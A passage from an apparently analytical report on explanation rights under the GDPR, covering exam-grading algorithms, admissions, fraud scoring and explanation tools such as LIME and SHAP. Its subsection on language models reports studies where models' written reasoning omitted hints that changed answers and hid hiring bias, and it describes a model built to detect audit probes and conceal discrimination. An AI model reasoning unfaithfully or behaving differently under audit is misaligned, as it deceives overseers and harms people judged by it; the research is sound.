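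Even with that sentence, the student could not have done much. Only a school could appeal, and only over errors such as wrong data. The guide ruled out appeals against the teachers' grade, the ranking or the model itself. Ofqual reasoned that nobody was better placed than the teachers to judge, and that moving one student up the ranking could push another down. A student who disagreed could sit the exam in the autumn, which for many courses meant starting university a year late.

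These limits would have been difficult to defend if Article 22 had applied. When a statute authorised an automated decision, British law gave people the right to ask for the decision to be reconsidered or for a new one not based solely on automated processing. An appeal confined to clerical errors would not have satisfied either request.

### Four days in August

Lawyers began preparing challenges at once. One, backed by the campaign group Foxglove, combined arguments under the GDPR with claims that the grades were irrational, discriminatory and contrary to Ofqual's statutory objectives, according to ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) pointed out that the ICO told students to raise their concerns with the exam boards first, a condition that does not appear in the GDPR's rules on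 complaints.

On 15 August Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and then retracted them, as an MP recalled when a House of Commons committee questioned Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor. On 17 August, before any court had ruled, Ofqual replaced the model's results with the teachers' grades, but let students keep their calculated grade if it was higher. GRC World Forums reported later that week that the ICO's enquiries were continuing, but they do not appear to have led to a finding on Article 22.

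The students therefore won without anyone deciding whether they had been owed an explanation. They could blame a minister and criticise a published model, and public pressure worked faster than any complaint could have.

### The International Baccalaureate and the Norwegian draft order

The International Baccalaureate (IB), a school-leaving diploma taught in more than 150 countries, is run by an organisation that has its headquarters in Switzerland and answers to no national education minister. The organisation cancelled its 2020 exams and used a model to award grades instead. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* lists the model's three inputs as coursework, teachers' predictions and "school context", which drew on a school's earlier results and predictions.

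The IB did not disclose how much each factor counted. The Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) had to write to the organisation to find out how the grading differed from a normal year, after receiving letters from distressed graduates and their parents. In Denmark, an MP complained in a question to the higher education ministry (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet) that the algorithm was unpublished.

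Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, went further. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. In early August 2020 the authority gave notice that it intended to order the IB to redo the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, set out its grounds:

- The grades were unfair because they depended partly on how other students at the same school had performed in the past.
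- They were not accurate enough, since a school's record may not reflect what one student can do.
- The method was not transparent, given how much the grades mattered to students' futures.

The authority based its case on the GDPR's general principles, so it did not need to prove that the decision was solely automated. It also wanted any new model to come with an explanation of how each factor was weighted.

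The IB had until 21 August to respond. On 17 August, it adjusted its results and promised that nobody's grade would fall. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020) suggested that the Norwegian investigation might have contributed to the change, but many students remained unhappy a week later because their grades still came from the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) noted on 28 August that the IB had responded to the concerns, "at least in part", by making the adjustment. It is unclear whether Datatilsynet ever made its order final.

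An order covering only Norway would have been awkward to carry out because the International Baccalaureate (IB) had graded students everywhere by the same method. A national authority could therefore put pressure on an organisation that no single country's education law governed. Some students got better grades as a result, but the IB apparently did not disclose the weights used in its grading method.

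### Parcoursup and the universities' local rules

The French government published the software for Parcoursup, the platform that has handled applications to higher education since 2018, but not the rules that individual universities used to rank applicants. Parcoursup collects the applications, and a committee for each course then ranks the candidates, often with a spreadsheet that weights their marks, before the platform sends out the offers.

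Data protection law helped to create this arrangement. In 2017 the CNIL gave the ministry formal notice over APB, Parcoursup's predecessor. APB's software alone decided who got a place on oversubscribed courses without selective entry, and the CNIL objected both to this and to how poorly applicants were informed. Parcoursup added committees to the procedure, which addressed the first objection but also gave universities a reason to say that their decisions were not solely automated and so fell outside Article 22.

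French administrative law generally requires public bodies to disclose the rules of any algorithm they use in reaching an individual decision, even if an official makes the final choice. The 2018 law that set up Parcoursup made an exception to protect the secrecy of admissions committees' deliberations. A university met its duty if it told applicants that they could ask for the criteria and methods the committee had used to examine their applications, and the educational reasons for its decision.

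The student union UNEF sought access to universities' admissions algorithms. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the local university to hand over its algorithms in February 2019, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned that ruling in June because only applicants could request this information, and only about their own cases. The dispute then reached the Constitutional Council.

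On 3 April 2020 the Council upheld the exception with a condition. It accepted that secrecy protected the committees' independence, and noted that the committees could not base a decision exclusively on an algorithm. But it found that denying the information to everyone except the applicants, even after admissions had ended, would disproportionately restrict the right of access to administrative documents. Once the national procedure is over, each institution must therefore publish the criteria it applied and state how far it used algorithms.

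An applicant can now read that report and ask for the reasons in her own case, but she has no right to see the spreadsheet. Suppose a committee counts mathematics for 40% and ranks her 310th for 300 places. It may truthfully tell her that her mathematics results were weaker than those of admitted candidates, but she could not use that explanation to check the arithmetic or find out that one more mark would have been enough. The report is also published too late to help anyone choose where to apply that year, although the next year's applicants can use it.

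### Dutch students picked out for a fraud check

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant than those at home. From 2012 the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help choose which students to check. The score was higher for students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. Staff then narrowed the selection, and inspectors visited the remaining students' addresses. Students who failed the check had to repay the extra money and could be fined.

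The score did not use ethnicity, but in June 2023 journalists reported that students with a migration background made up a strikingly large share of those accused, and the minister stopped the use of the score. The accountants PwC investigated and found indirect discrimination, and the government apologised for it in March 2024. That November the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO could not justify its criteria. The government set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students.

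DUO does not appear to have told students that a score had helped select them for a home visit. Dutch administrative law required it to give reasons when it reclaimed a grant, but those reasons concerned the evidence that the student lived at home, such as what the inspectors had found, and not why the student had been selected. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also gave students little help, since DUO could argue that selection for a visit was not yet a decision with significant effects, and that a human had made the decision that followed.

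Even a list of the three factors would not have revealed the discrimination. A student could have learned that he scored high because he lived near his parents without learning that students with a migration background lived near their parents more often. Discovering that required comparing thousands of cases, as Edwards and Veale had argued in 2017.

### Software that watches exams

Regulators have also examined the programs that monitor students taking exams at home. Rosengaard (2021), in *The Danish Data Protection Agency*, reported that the Danish authority had cleared the IT University of Copenhagen's use of one such program, ProctorExam, in spring 2020. The Italian authority, however, fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 in September 2021 over its use of such monitoring, partly because the university had not informed students properly.

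Neither case established what a university must tell a student whom the software has flagged for cheating. A lecturer usually reviews the recording before the university punishes anyone, so the university can again argue that a person made the decision. The EU's AI Act classes software for admissions, marking and exam monitoring as high-risk.

### What a duty to give reasons can reach

The most useful disclosure about the A-level model came through freedom of information law. On 15 August 2020, someone asked Ofqual what percentage of grades it had raised or lowered at each school. Ofqual refused, first arguing that the figures were personal data and later that disclosure would harm its relations with schools. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2021) ordered Ofqual to release the figures within 35 days. The requester wanted to know whether pupils from poorer areas had suffered most, which no student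 could have learned from an access request for their own data.

The ICO enforces both the GDPR and freedom of information law. It issued a clear order under freedom of information law within a year. Article 22 of the GDPR appears in the notice only as one of the concerns people had raised about the model.

Public law has two advantages here. It applies to public bodies whether or not an official took part in the decision, so there is mostly no need to argue over whether the decision was "solely" automated. Unions, journalists and others who were not affected by the decision can also use it to obtain information. The Italian teachers posted far from home and UNEF in France both relied on principles of this kind.

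But public law can create exceptions as easily as duties, as the Parcoursup statute shows, and it rarely applies to private organisations. The GDPR got a response from the IB, and in the Dutch case it let a regulator condemn a selection method that DUO had never had to justify to the students. In both cases the authority relied on fairness and could examine the whole system. The right to an individual explanation did not secure either result. A student rejected by a private university will usually have only that right, and will still have to show that no committee genuinely considered the application.

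## Whether explanation software can show why a decision was made

The courts and regulators in these cases mostly assumed that a company could find out why its software had refused someone. A company can do this if the software uses a simple scoring rule. A company with a complex model may not know the reason, so it runs a second program that infers an explanation from the model's inputs and outputs. The accuracy of that explanation matters legally because, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a controller must describe the procedure it "actually applied".

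### Models people can read and models they cannot

The invented scorecard that gave the woman in Linz 510 points, 90 too few for a phone contract, can be read directly, so a second program would reveal nothing more about how it produced her score.

A random forest is harder to explain because it combines the results of many decision trees, each a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. A person could read any one tree, but not several hundred at once. The lender can still reproduce the result exactly, but has no short account of how the data led to it.

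Explanation programs explain a model's decision by feeding altered data into the model and recording how the results change. The best-known programs work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. They produce a simplified description of the model's behaviour, and this description can be wrong.

### LIME: a straight line through similar cases

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one result at a time:

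1. It creates many altered versions of the applicant's data.
2. It runs the model on each version.
3. It gives more weight to the versions that most resemble the applicant.
4. It fits a simple formula to the results and reports the number attached to each factor.

The simple formula is a weighted sum of the factors:

> g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here z is one altered version of the data. If f(z) is the real model's result and π(z) is the weight for similarity, LIME looks for the values of w that make this total as small as possible:

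> Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

The smaller the total, the better the simple formula imitates the model near the applicant.

On the scorecard, LIME gives the correct points as long as the altered versions stay within five years at the address. Each year adds 20 points, each €100 of income adds 2, and each missed payment subtracts 60. If the programmer instead spreads the versions evenly over every whole number of years from 0 to 10 and weights them equally, the best straight line gives each year only 10 points, because years beyond the fifth add nothing. The woman in Linz has been at her address for one year, so another year would add 20 points. The explanation would show only half of that gain because of a setting she doesn't know about.

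LIME also creates its altered versions at random, so two runs on the same refusal can produce different explanations.

### SHAP: dividing up the shortfall

SHAP measures the gap between an applicant's result and a reference result, then gives each factor a share of that gap. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SHAP software package had been downloaded 193 million times by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, a popular counterfactual program.

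The method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. In SHAP the factors are the players. The software begins with the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's data one factor at a time, and notes how far each swap moves the result. The size of a move can depend on which swaps came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order. That average is the factor's Shapley value:

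> φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of factors, S is a set of factors already swapped in, not including factor j, and v(S) is the result with the factors in S swapped in. The sum covers every possible S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. The values always add up to the whole gap. In practice, the software usually averages over a group of people instead of using a single reference applicant.

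The order of the swaps doesn't affect the points on the scorecard, because each factor adds or subtracts points independently of the others. It does matter if the agency applies SHAP to the decision instead of the score. For example, a reference applicant who has lived at her address for two years, earns €3,000 a month and has no missed payment scores exactly 600 points and is accepted. Replacing any one of these facts with the Linz applicant's turns acceptance into refusal, and further swaps change nothing. Each factor comes first in a third of the orders, so SHAP attributes a third of the refusal to each, even though the Linz applicant's income lowered her score by 10 points and her missed payment lowered it by 60.

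The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with the number of factors. Three factors have 8 combinations, twelve have 4,096, and thirty have more than a billion. For many models, the software therefore has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### How the main reason depends on the comparison

The choice of reference applicant can change which factor is given as the main reason, even when the arithmetic is exact. The table divides the Linz applicant's shortfall in points among her three factors.

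| Compared with | Their score | Address | Income | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average applicant: four years, €3,000, no missed payment | 640 | −60 | −10 | −60 |
| One who just passes: two years, €3,000, no missed payment | 600 | −20 | −10 | −60 |
| Another who just passes: five years, €3,000, one missed payment | 600 | −80 | −10 | 0 |

The main reason given for refusing an applicant can depend on whom the software compares her with. If it compares her with the average applicant, her short time at her address and her missed payment count equally, so the agency could put either first in its letter. The missed payment is clearly the main reason when she is compared with one applicant who just passes. When she is compared with another who just passes but also missed a payment, the missed payment no longer counts, and her short time at the address accounts for nearly all of the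 difference.

All three rows are true, so an agency that wanted to avoid discussing a doubtful entry in its records could give her the third without saying anything false.

Comparing her with someone who just passes is more sensible than using the average, because she needed 600 points, not 640. But many combinations of data add up to 600, so even under a rule requiring that comparison, the agency could choose which combination to use. It should at least have to state whom it compared her with and list all her data. She would then see the missed payment even if the software attributed none of her shortfall to it.

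A dishonest company can build a model that hides discrimination from LIME and SHAP, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. Both methods run the model on invented people, many of whom have unrealistic combinations of data, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years at the same address. The model can detect these cases and apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real applicants. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews this and similar work and concludes that methods using only a model's inputs and outputs can never certify that it treats groups by the same criteria. An authority that suspects discrimination should therefore demand the model and the real decisions as well as the company's explanations.

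### Counterfactual search and the meaning of "smallest"

A counterfactual program looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would have altered the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018), partly as a way to explain decisions without revealing the model. The Court of Justice later suggested explanations of this kind. In its simplest form, the search is:

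> Find the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≥ 600.

Here x is the applicant's real data and x′ the altered version. (The published formula replaces the strict condition with a penalty for missing the target, which suits models that a computer can only search step by step.)

To measure distance, the program needs a rule for how many euros of income count as much as one year at an address. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed scaling each factor by how much it varies in the data. Other scales are possible and lead to different letters. Suppose one year and one missed payment each count as one unit, and the program adds up the units.

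| Income that counts as one unit | Smallest change that leads to acceptance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €250 | No missed payment and three years at the address | 3 |
| €2,000 | No missed payment and an income of €4,000 | 1.75 |
| €5,000 | An income of €7,000 | 0.9 |

The last scale produces the misleading kind of letter that mentions only her income. A line of code that few people outside the company will ever read can produce that letter without anyone picking it by hand. DiCE reduces the problem by offering several different counterfactuals, but someone still has to choose the scale and how many counterfactuals to show.

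### Whether an explanation can prove a decision wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that the standard explanation methods give people too little information to contest a decision.

A lender's refusal can be mistaken in two ways. The applicant might in fact have repaid the loan, which nobody can know in advance. Or a correct estimate from her data might have put her risk within the lender's own limit, in which case the lender should have accepted her by its own standards.

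Defenders of explanations usually expect people to combine them with common sense. For example, LIME might report that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval, and she might cite this absurd result as proof that the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if her common sense is right and LIME's formula closely approximates the model, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar applicants. The model may be wrong about someone who wants €6,000 and right about her, who wants €4,000. They prove comparable results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a program that finds short if-then rules. Since nearly every model makes some mistakes, a lender could admit the error and stand by its refusal.

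They propose three other kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, so a lender could build 100 models that are about equally accurate. If 70 refuse the applicant and 30 accept her, then at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. Unless the lender has a reason to trust its own model more than the others, there is at least a 30% chance that it decided her case wrongly.
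- **Wrong data that changed the result.** To find out, people need to see their data and try corrected values in the model.
- **Relevant facts the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce dated drafts of the essay.

The argument is convincing about errors of prediction, but it does not show that explanations are useless for contesting decisions. The proofs do not cover discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set aside, or SHAP, apart from a remark about one variant. The Finnish man who learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman did not need to prove that the model had misjudged his finances. Explanations can also reveal errors in a person's data.

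Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all of this evidence. This is plausible for a person's own data and for the chance to submit new facts. But no court in the cases described here has made a lender train extra models to see whether they agree, and a lender that built only one model could reasonably object to the cost.

### How researchers and lawyers rate the methods

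In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) ranked ten explanation methods against the AI Act, including its right to an explanation in Article 86. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as whether it names only factors that mattered and whether similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT produced the initial scores, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68 and a rule-based version of SHAP with 0.67. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE and 0.40 for LIME.

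LIME's low score is believable because its results vary so much. SHAP's lead is less secure because it depends on full marks for faithfulness. The researchers gave those marks to exact SHAP values and warned that estimates can be less faithful. If SHAP scored 3 out of 5 for faithfulness instead, it would fall just behind Anchors. The researchers checked that the ranking held when they changed the weight of each legal requirement, but they did not vary the scores themselves. They also state that SHAP's results depend on the comparison group, but they did not separately score a company's freedom to choose that group. They present the totals as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

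State and colleagues asked legal experts to judge actual explanations of credit refusals. They trained a random forest on German credit data, and the model classified 81.5% of the test cases correctly. They then produced explanations for its refusals of two customers, one who was in fact a high risk and one who was not. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

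Every expert saw a general SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three individual explanations, which came from SHAP, DiCE and LORE. LORE gives one rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to acceptance. Most experts found the explanations unhelpful for understanding the decision and unsuitable for checking whether it was lawful. One said of the pictures that "it was very unclear what actually was going on". The experts rated the general chart worst. A small majority thought DiCE's counterfactuals would help a customer contest the refusal, but not check whether it was lawful and fair. The experts were evenly split on whether the individual SHAP charts would help a customer contest it.

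The experts gave nearly the same answers about the correct refusal as about the mistaken one. Nine participants are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with the claim by Freiesleben and colleagues that such explanations do not reveal which refusals are mistaken. The experts also judged fairly raw charts and tables with short descriptions, which one of them called an intermediate stage before the final product. Several wanted plain text, which a bank could provide without changing the method.

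*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared explanation methods with what the law requires in data protection, product liability and company directors' duties. It found that each area of law needs different properties and that existing methods fully satisfy none of them, especially on correctness and estimates of confidence. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), also questioned whether anyone could use the methods securely and reliably to assess AI products or protect consumers.

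### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models can write fluent explanations of their own decisions, which makes them attractive for screening job applications and drafting rejection letters. Researchers test these explanations by changing something that affects the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

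Karvonen and Marks ran a test closer to employment law in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They had several models decide which applicants to interview, and varied details that indicated race and sex. When they added realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

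Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages may not describe current systems. An employer would have to repeat the test on the model it uses before it had good grounds for telling a rejected applicant that the model's stated reasons were the real ones.

The risk is smaller when a language model only rewrites the output of a scorecard. If the agency in Linz used a language model to turn her points into a polite letter, a simple program could check every figure against the scorecard before the letter went out.

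### Replacing the complex model with a readable one

Readable models, which Metikoš and Rudin both favour, would avoid most of these problems. Rudin wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that complex models often predict no better than simple ones on well-prepared tabular data, such as a table with a row for each person and columns for income and missed payments. If so, a lender would lose little accuracy by choosing a model its customers can check.

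The evidence mostly supports Rudin, with some exceptions in credit. Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data and found that several complex methods, including random forests, predicted better than logistic regression, the simple method that lenders traditionally use. More recent readable models do better. They fit a separate curve for each factor and add up the results, so they can capture effects like the five-year limit in the scorecard. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these models against seven common alternatives on 20 sets of tabular data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

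Averages over public data sets do not show how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using a readable model. If the loss were one percentage point, a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 1,000 more mistakes. Some of these would be refusals of people who would have repaid, and a clear explanation would do little to help them. A lender that relies on a complex model should therefore have to show how much accuracy it gains on its own applicants. If the gain is negligible, the lender has no good reason to prefer a model it cannot explain. Freiesleben and colleagues likewise note that a company choosing among equally well-supported models can take readability into account.

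A readable model does not guarantee simple explanations. State and colleagues point out that lay people may need help even with models that experts consider interpretable, and almost anyone would struggle to understand a scorecard with 200 factors. The problem of choosing a comparison also remains, since all three rows of the Linz applicant's table came from a readable scorecard. But if the agency publishes its rules, as SCHUFA has done with its new score, the applicant can choose the comparison herself.

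This solution works less well for CVs, essays and recorded interviews, which do not come as columns of facts. An employer could have a language model extract each applicant's years of experience and qualifications, then apply a published scorecard to them. Applicants could check the extracted facts against their own CVs and catch mistakes such as a missing job. But if the employer asked the model to rate each applicant's "communication skills" from 1 to 10, the scorecard would show how much the rating counted but not how the model produced it.

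## How often people get an explanation, and whether it helps them

An accurate explanation can help people only if they ask for it and the company answers. Researchers have measured how many people know their rights and how companies answer requests, mostly with small samples and mostly before 2022. There is much less evidence on whether an explanation changes anything for the person who receives it.

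### Who knows their rights, and who complains

In April 2025 the research firm Invior surveyed 1,480 adults for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results a year later. According to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), 37% of respondents did not know that they could have a human step in when software makes an important decision about them. The same share believed in a right "not to be treated by a computer", which Invior had invented as a check. 89% knew that they could ask an organisation what it does with their data. PPC Land reports no figure for the right to an explanation.

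People also have to suspect that software was involved. When Invior described someone who visits party-supply websites and then sees party advertisements everywhere, 87% of respondents thought an algorithm was probably responsible. Only 39% thought so about an applicant rejected by several large companies, and 36% about a man who had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing. The housing example came from a real case, in which a man the authority calls Jason made an access request and discovered that software had excluded him because of an error in how it calculated his income.

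Nineteen per cent of respondents said an organisation had made an unfavourable decision about them that it could not explain. Their examples included refused loans, blocked accounts and rejected job applications, though some of these decisions may not have involved software. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 39% did not complain at all, and 5%, or about 1% of all respondents, went to the data protection authority.

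People who did not complain mostly did not know that they could or how to do it. Some 31% did not know they could complain and 27% did not know where or how, while 18% saw no point in it. This supports Edwards and Veale's worry that individual rights demand too much of people, but it also suggests an easy improvement, since a company could say in its refusal letter that people can complain and how. People may know less than the survey suggests, because only 15% of those invited completed the online questionnaire.

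### What companies sent back

In the first half of 2017, under the Directive that preceded the GDPR, Ausloos and Dewitte sent access requests to about 60 online services. They concluded in *Shattering one-way mirrors* (2018) that most companies did not handle such requests adequately, but their study covers access to data in general. Sørum and Presthus (2020) sent requests to 15 consumer companies under the GDPR, and none explained its algorithms or automated decisions.

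The most informative test of the right to an explanation is *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022), in which volunteers asked 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden about the logic behind their home insurance premiums. Each insurer received one request, which cited the GDPR. The Swedish volunteers wrote between December 2018 and March 2019, and the others between December 2020 and May 2021.

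Two insurers, one Finnish and one Polish, never replied. Many of the other 24 named the kinds of data they used, such as address and age. At least four, two in Denmark and two in Sweden, described how particular facts raised or lowered the price. One of them told its customer that people in areas with few burglaries pay less. Two Danish insurers came closest to an individual explanation, listing the customer's own data and the exact price reductions in the calculation. So about one reply in six described the logic usefully, and about one in twelve came close to explaining an individual result.

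Several insurers denied that they had made an automated decision. A Finnish company argued that a price is an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish insurer said that its software played only a supporting role. Many also cited business secrets, although some of these were fairly open about everything else.

In Germany, researchers watched 12 people ask their household insurers a similar question in spring 2021. None had used the right of access before. They wrote to 11 companies, including nine of the country's ten largest insurers. One company never answered and another took more than four months. A third replied with a form asking its customer to consent to advertising. Two customers of the same insurer received different answers to the same letter. Four of the 11 gave some information about the data and the logic, and one of these listed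 the factors and their numerical weights.

These results don't show that most of the insurers broke the law. The price of home insurance may not affect people significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, so some insurers may have told their customers more than they had to. The samples are also small, and Dexe and colleagues recruited mostly people they knew. No comparable test of lenders or employers seems to exist, although a refused loan or job application would raise the legal question much more clearly.

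Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 countries between December 2020 and July 2021 and received 21 completed questionnaires. Only ten authorities said whether companies that use automated decisions describe how their algorithms work when people ask; three said yes and seven said no. Yet 69% of the authorities that gave a view considered such a description essential.

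The authorities were just as negative about how companies explain the "envisaged consequences" of a decision, which Article 15 also requires. One of eight said companies list the advantages and disadvantages for the person, and four of eight said companies tailor the explanation to the individual. These answers are regulators' impressions, and they probably make companies look worse than they are, because people who are satisfied with a reply do not write to a regulator.

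### Whether replies have improved since 2025

All these requests were made before the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment. No published study appears to have repeated them since, so it is not known whether companies now explain automated decisions more often. The insurers' poor replies are evidence about the GDPR's early years, when companies could still cite the regulators' 2018 guidelines to argue that a general explanation was enough.

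The newer figures are about access requests of every kind. *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, covers 121 requests connected with the group's own legal cases since 2018, with no more than two per company. It classes 16.5% of the requests (about 20) as having received a satisfactory reply and 53.7% an incomplete one; almost 30% got no answer. But noyb brings cases against companies it suspects of breaking the law, and it judged the replies itself. It also did not separate requests made before the 2025 judgment from later ones.

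The European Data Protection Board gave a more favourable assessment in January 2025, after national authorities had questioned 1,185 controllers about access requests. Two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average to high. Much of the evidence came from the controllers' own descriptions of what they do, so the method has the opposite bias from noyb's.

A long reply can still leave the logic of a decision unexplained. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) examined what six large online services sent to two long-standing users. Amazon's reply to one of them contained at least 47 folders. Someone looking for the reason behind one decision would have to know which folder contained it, if any did.

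Public bodies also struggle to give general explanations. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, studied the ten largest municipalities in the Netherlands and found that they published too little about the algorithms they use. It also requested their impact assessments under freedom of information law, and eight missed the legal deadline for deciding on the request.

### What an explanation does for the person who gets it

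The twelve German policyholders went through their insurers' replies with the researchers. The woman whose insurer had listed the weight of each factor could see what might lower her premium and could have compared the figures with another company's. Customers whose insurers had answered a different question felt less certain than before they asked. Good explanations can evidently help, but this group is too small to show how often.

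Laboratory experiments answer a narrower question more exactly. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) showed 127 volunteers the results of a simple program that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive. Some volunteers saw counterfactual explanations ("if she had drunk less, she would have been under the limit"), others saw causal explanations ("she was over the limit because she drank too much"), and the rest saw no explanation. The volunteers then had to predict the program's other decisions.

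Counterfactuals helped volunteers predict the decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations did. The volunteers still trusted the counterfactuals more and found them more satisfying. The Court of Justice has suggested counterfactuals as one way to explain a credit score. A company that chose a format by asking customers which explanation they preferred might not pick the one they learned most from.

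People may even trust an explanation that contains no information. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, gave 30 people meal recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. This supports Metikoš's description of explanations as a sedative, but only weakly, because the experiment was very small and a meal recommendation matters far less than a mortgage decision. People who have just been refused something they wanted may read an explanation more suspiciously.

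Experiments on loan decisions have mostly measured whether people feel fairly treated. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) had 267 people judge a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no effect from human oversight. This is awkward for the GDPR, which relies on human intervention as a safeguard, though people's impressions do not show whether a reviewer would have corrected mistakes.

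The style of an explanation matters mainly to people who can compare several, and a real applicant receives only one. *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (Binns and colleagues, 2018) tested several styles. People considered a decision less just when the company explained it by pointing to a similar earlier customer than when it listed the influence of each factor or said what would have changed the result, but this difference appeared mainly when they saw the styles side by side.

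*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The participants used the model and were not subject to its decisions, so the finding applies more directly to a loan officer reviewing a refusal than to the applicant. The officer may need a prompt to look for unusual facts in the file as well as a display of the model's weights. Unlike the participants, the applicant can recognise mistakes about his own life, as Jason did with his income.

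None of these experiments followed real complaints to see whether they succeeded. State and colleagues asked legal experts whether explanations would help a customer contest a refusal. It is therefore still unknown whether people who receive a good explanation get more decisions overturned than people who receive a poor one. A lender could find out by randomly sending each refused customer one of two versions of its letter and counting how many refusals its staff reversed in each group.

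### Complaints, fines and time

Many people who receive a bad answer or none complain to their data protection authority. In Ireland, 34% of GDPR complaints in 2024 concerned the right of access, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody. *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (Dutch News, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority intervened in about a third of the complaints it received. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, was concerned that many organisations responded poorly when people tried to use their rights.

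Complaints rarely end in a fine. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated from the European Data Protection Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 that authorities imposed a fine in 1.3% of their cases on average. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.84%. The rate was 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands.

Some of the complaints that did not lead to a fine were unfounded, and others may have led the authority to order the company to answer, which is worth more to the person than a fine. Custers and Heijne describe a Spanish customer who was refused a credit card by CaixaBank Payments and complained in 2020 that its answer was incomplete. The Spanish authority found that the company had not told him that software had made the decision or explained the logic, and ordered it to give a complete answer. But because fines are rare, companies have little reason to answer well before someone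 complains. The Dutch authority has signalled that it may start fining companies for breaches of the right of access, according to Linklaters' *Dutch Data Protection Authority Complaints Report 2025* (2026).

There seems to be no official average for how long a complaint about an explanation takes. The known cases took years. OQ waited about seven years for her win in Wiesbaden, and the French drivers waited about six for the large fine on Uber. These cases were probably slower than most, because disputes that reach the Court of Justice or involve several countries take longest. But in 2023, noyb found that authorities had largely failed to decide noyb's more than 800 cases in due time.

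### How many fines survive

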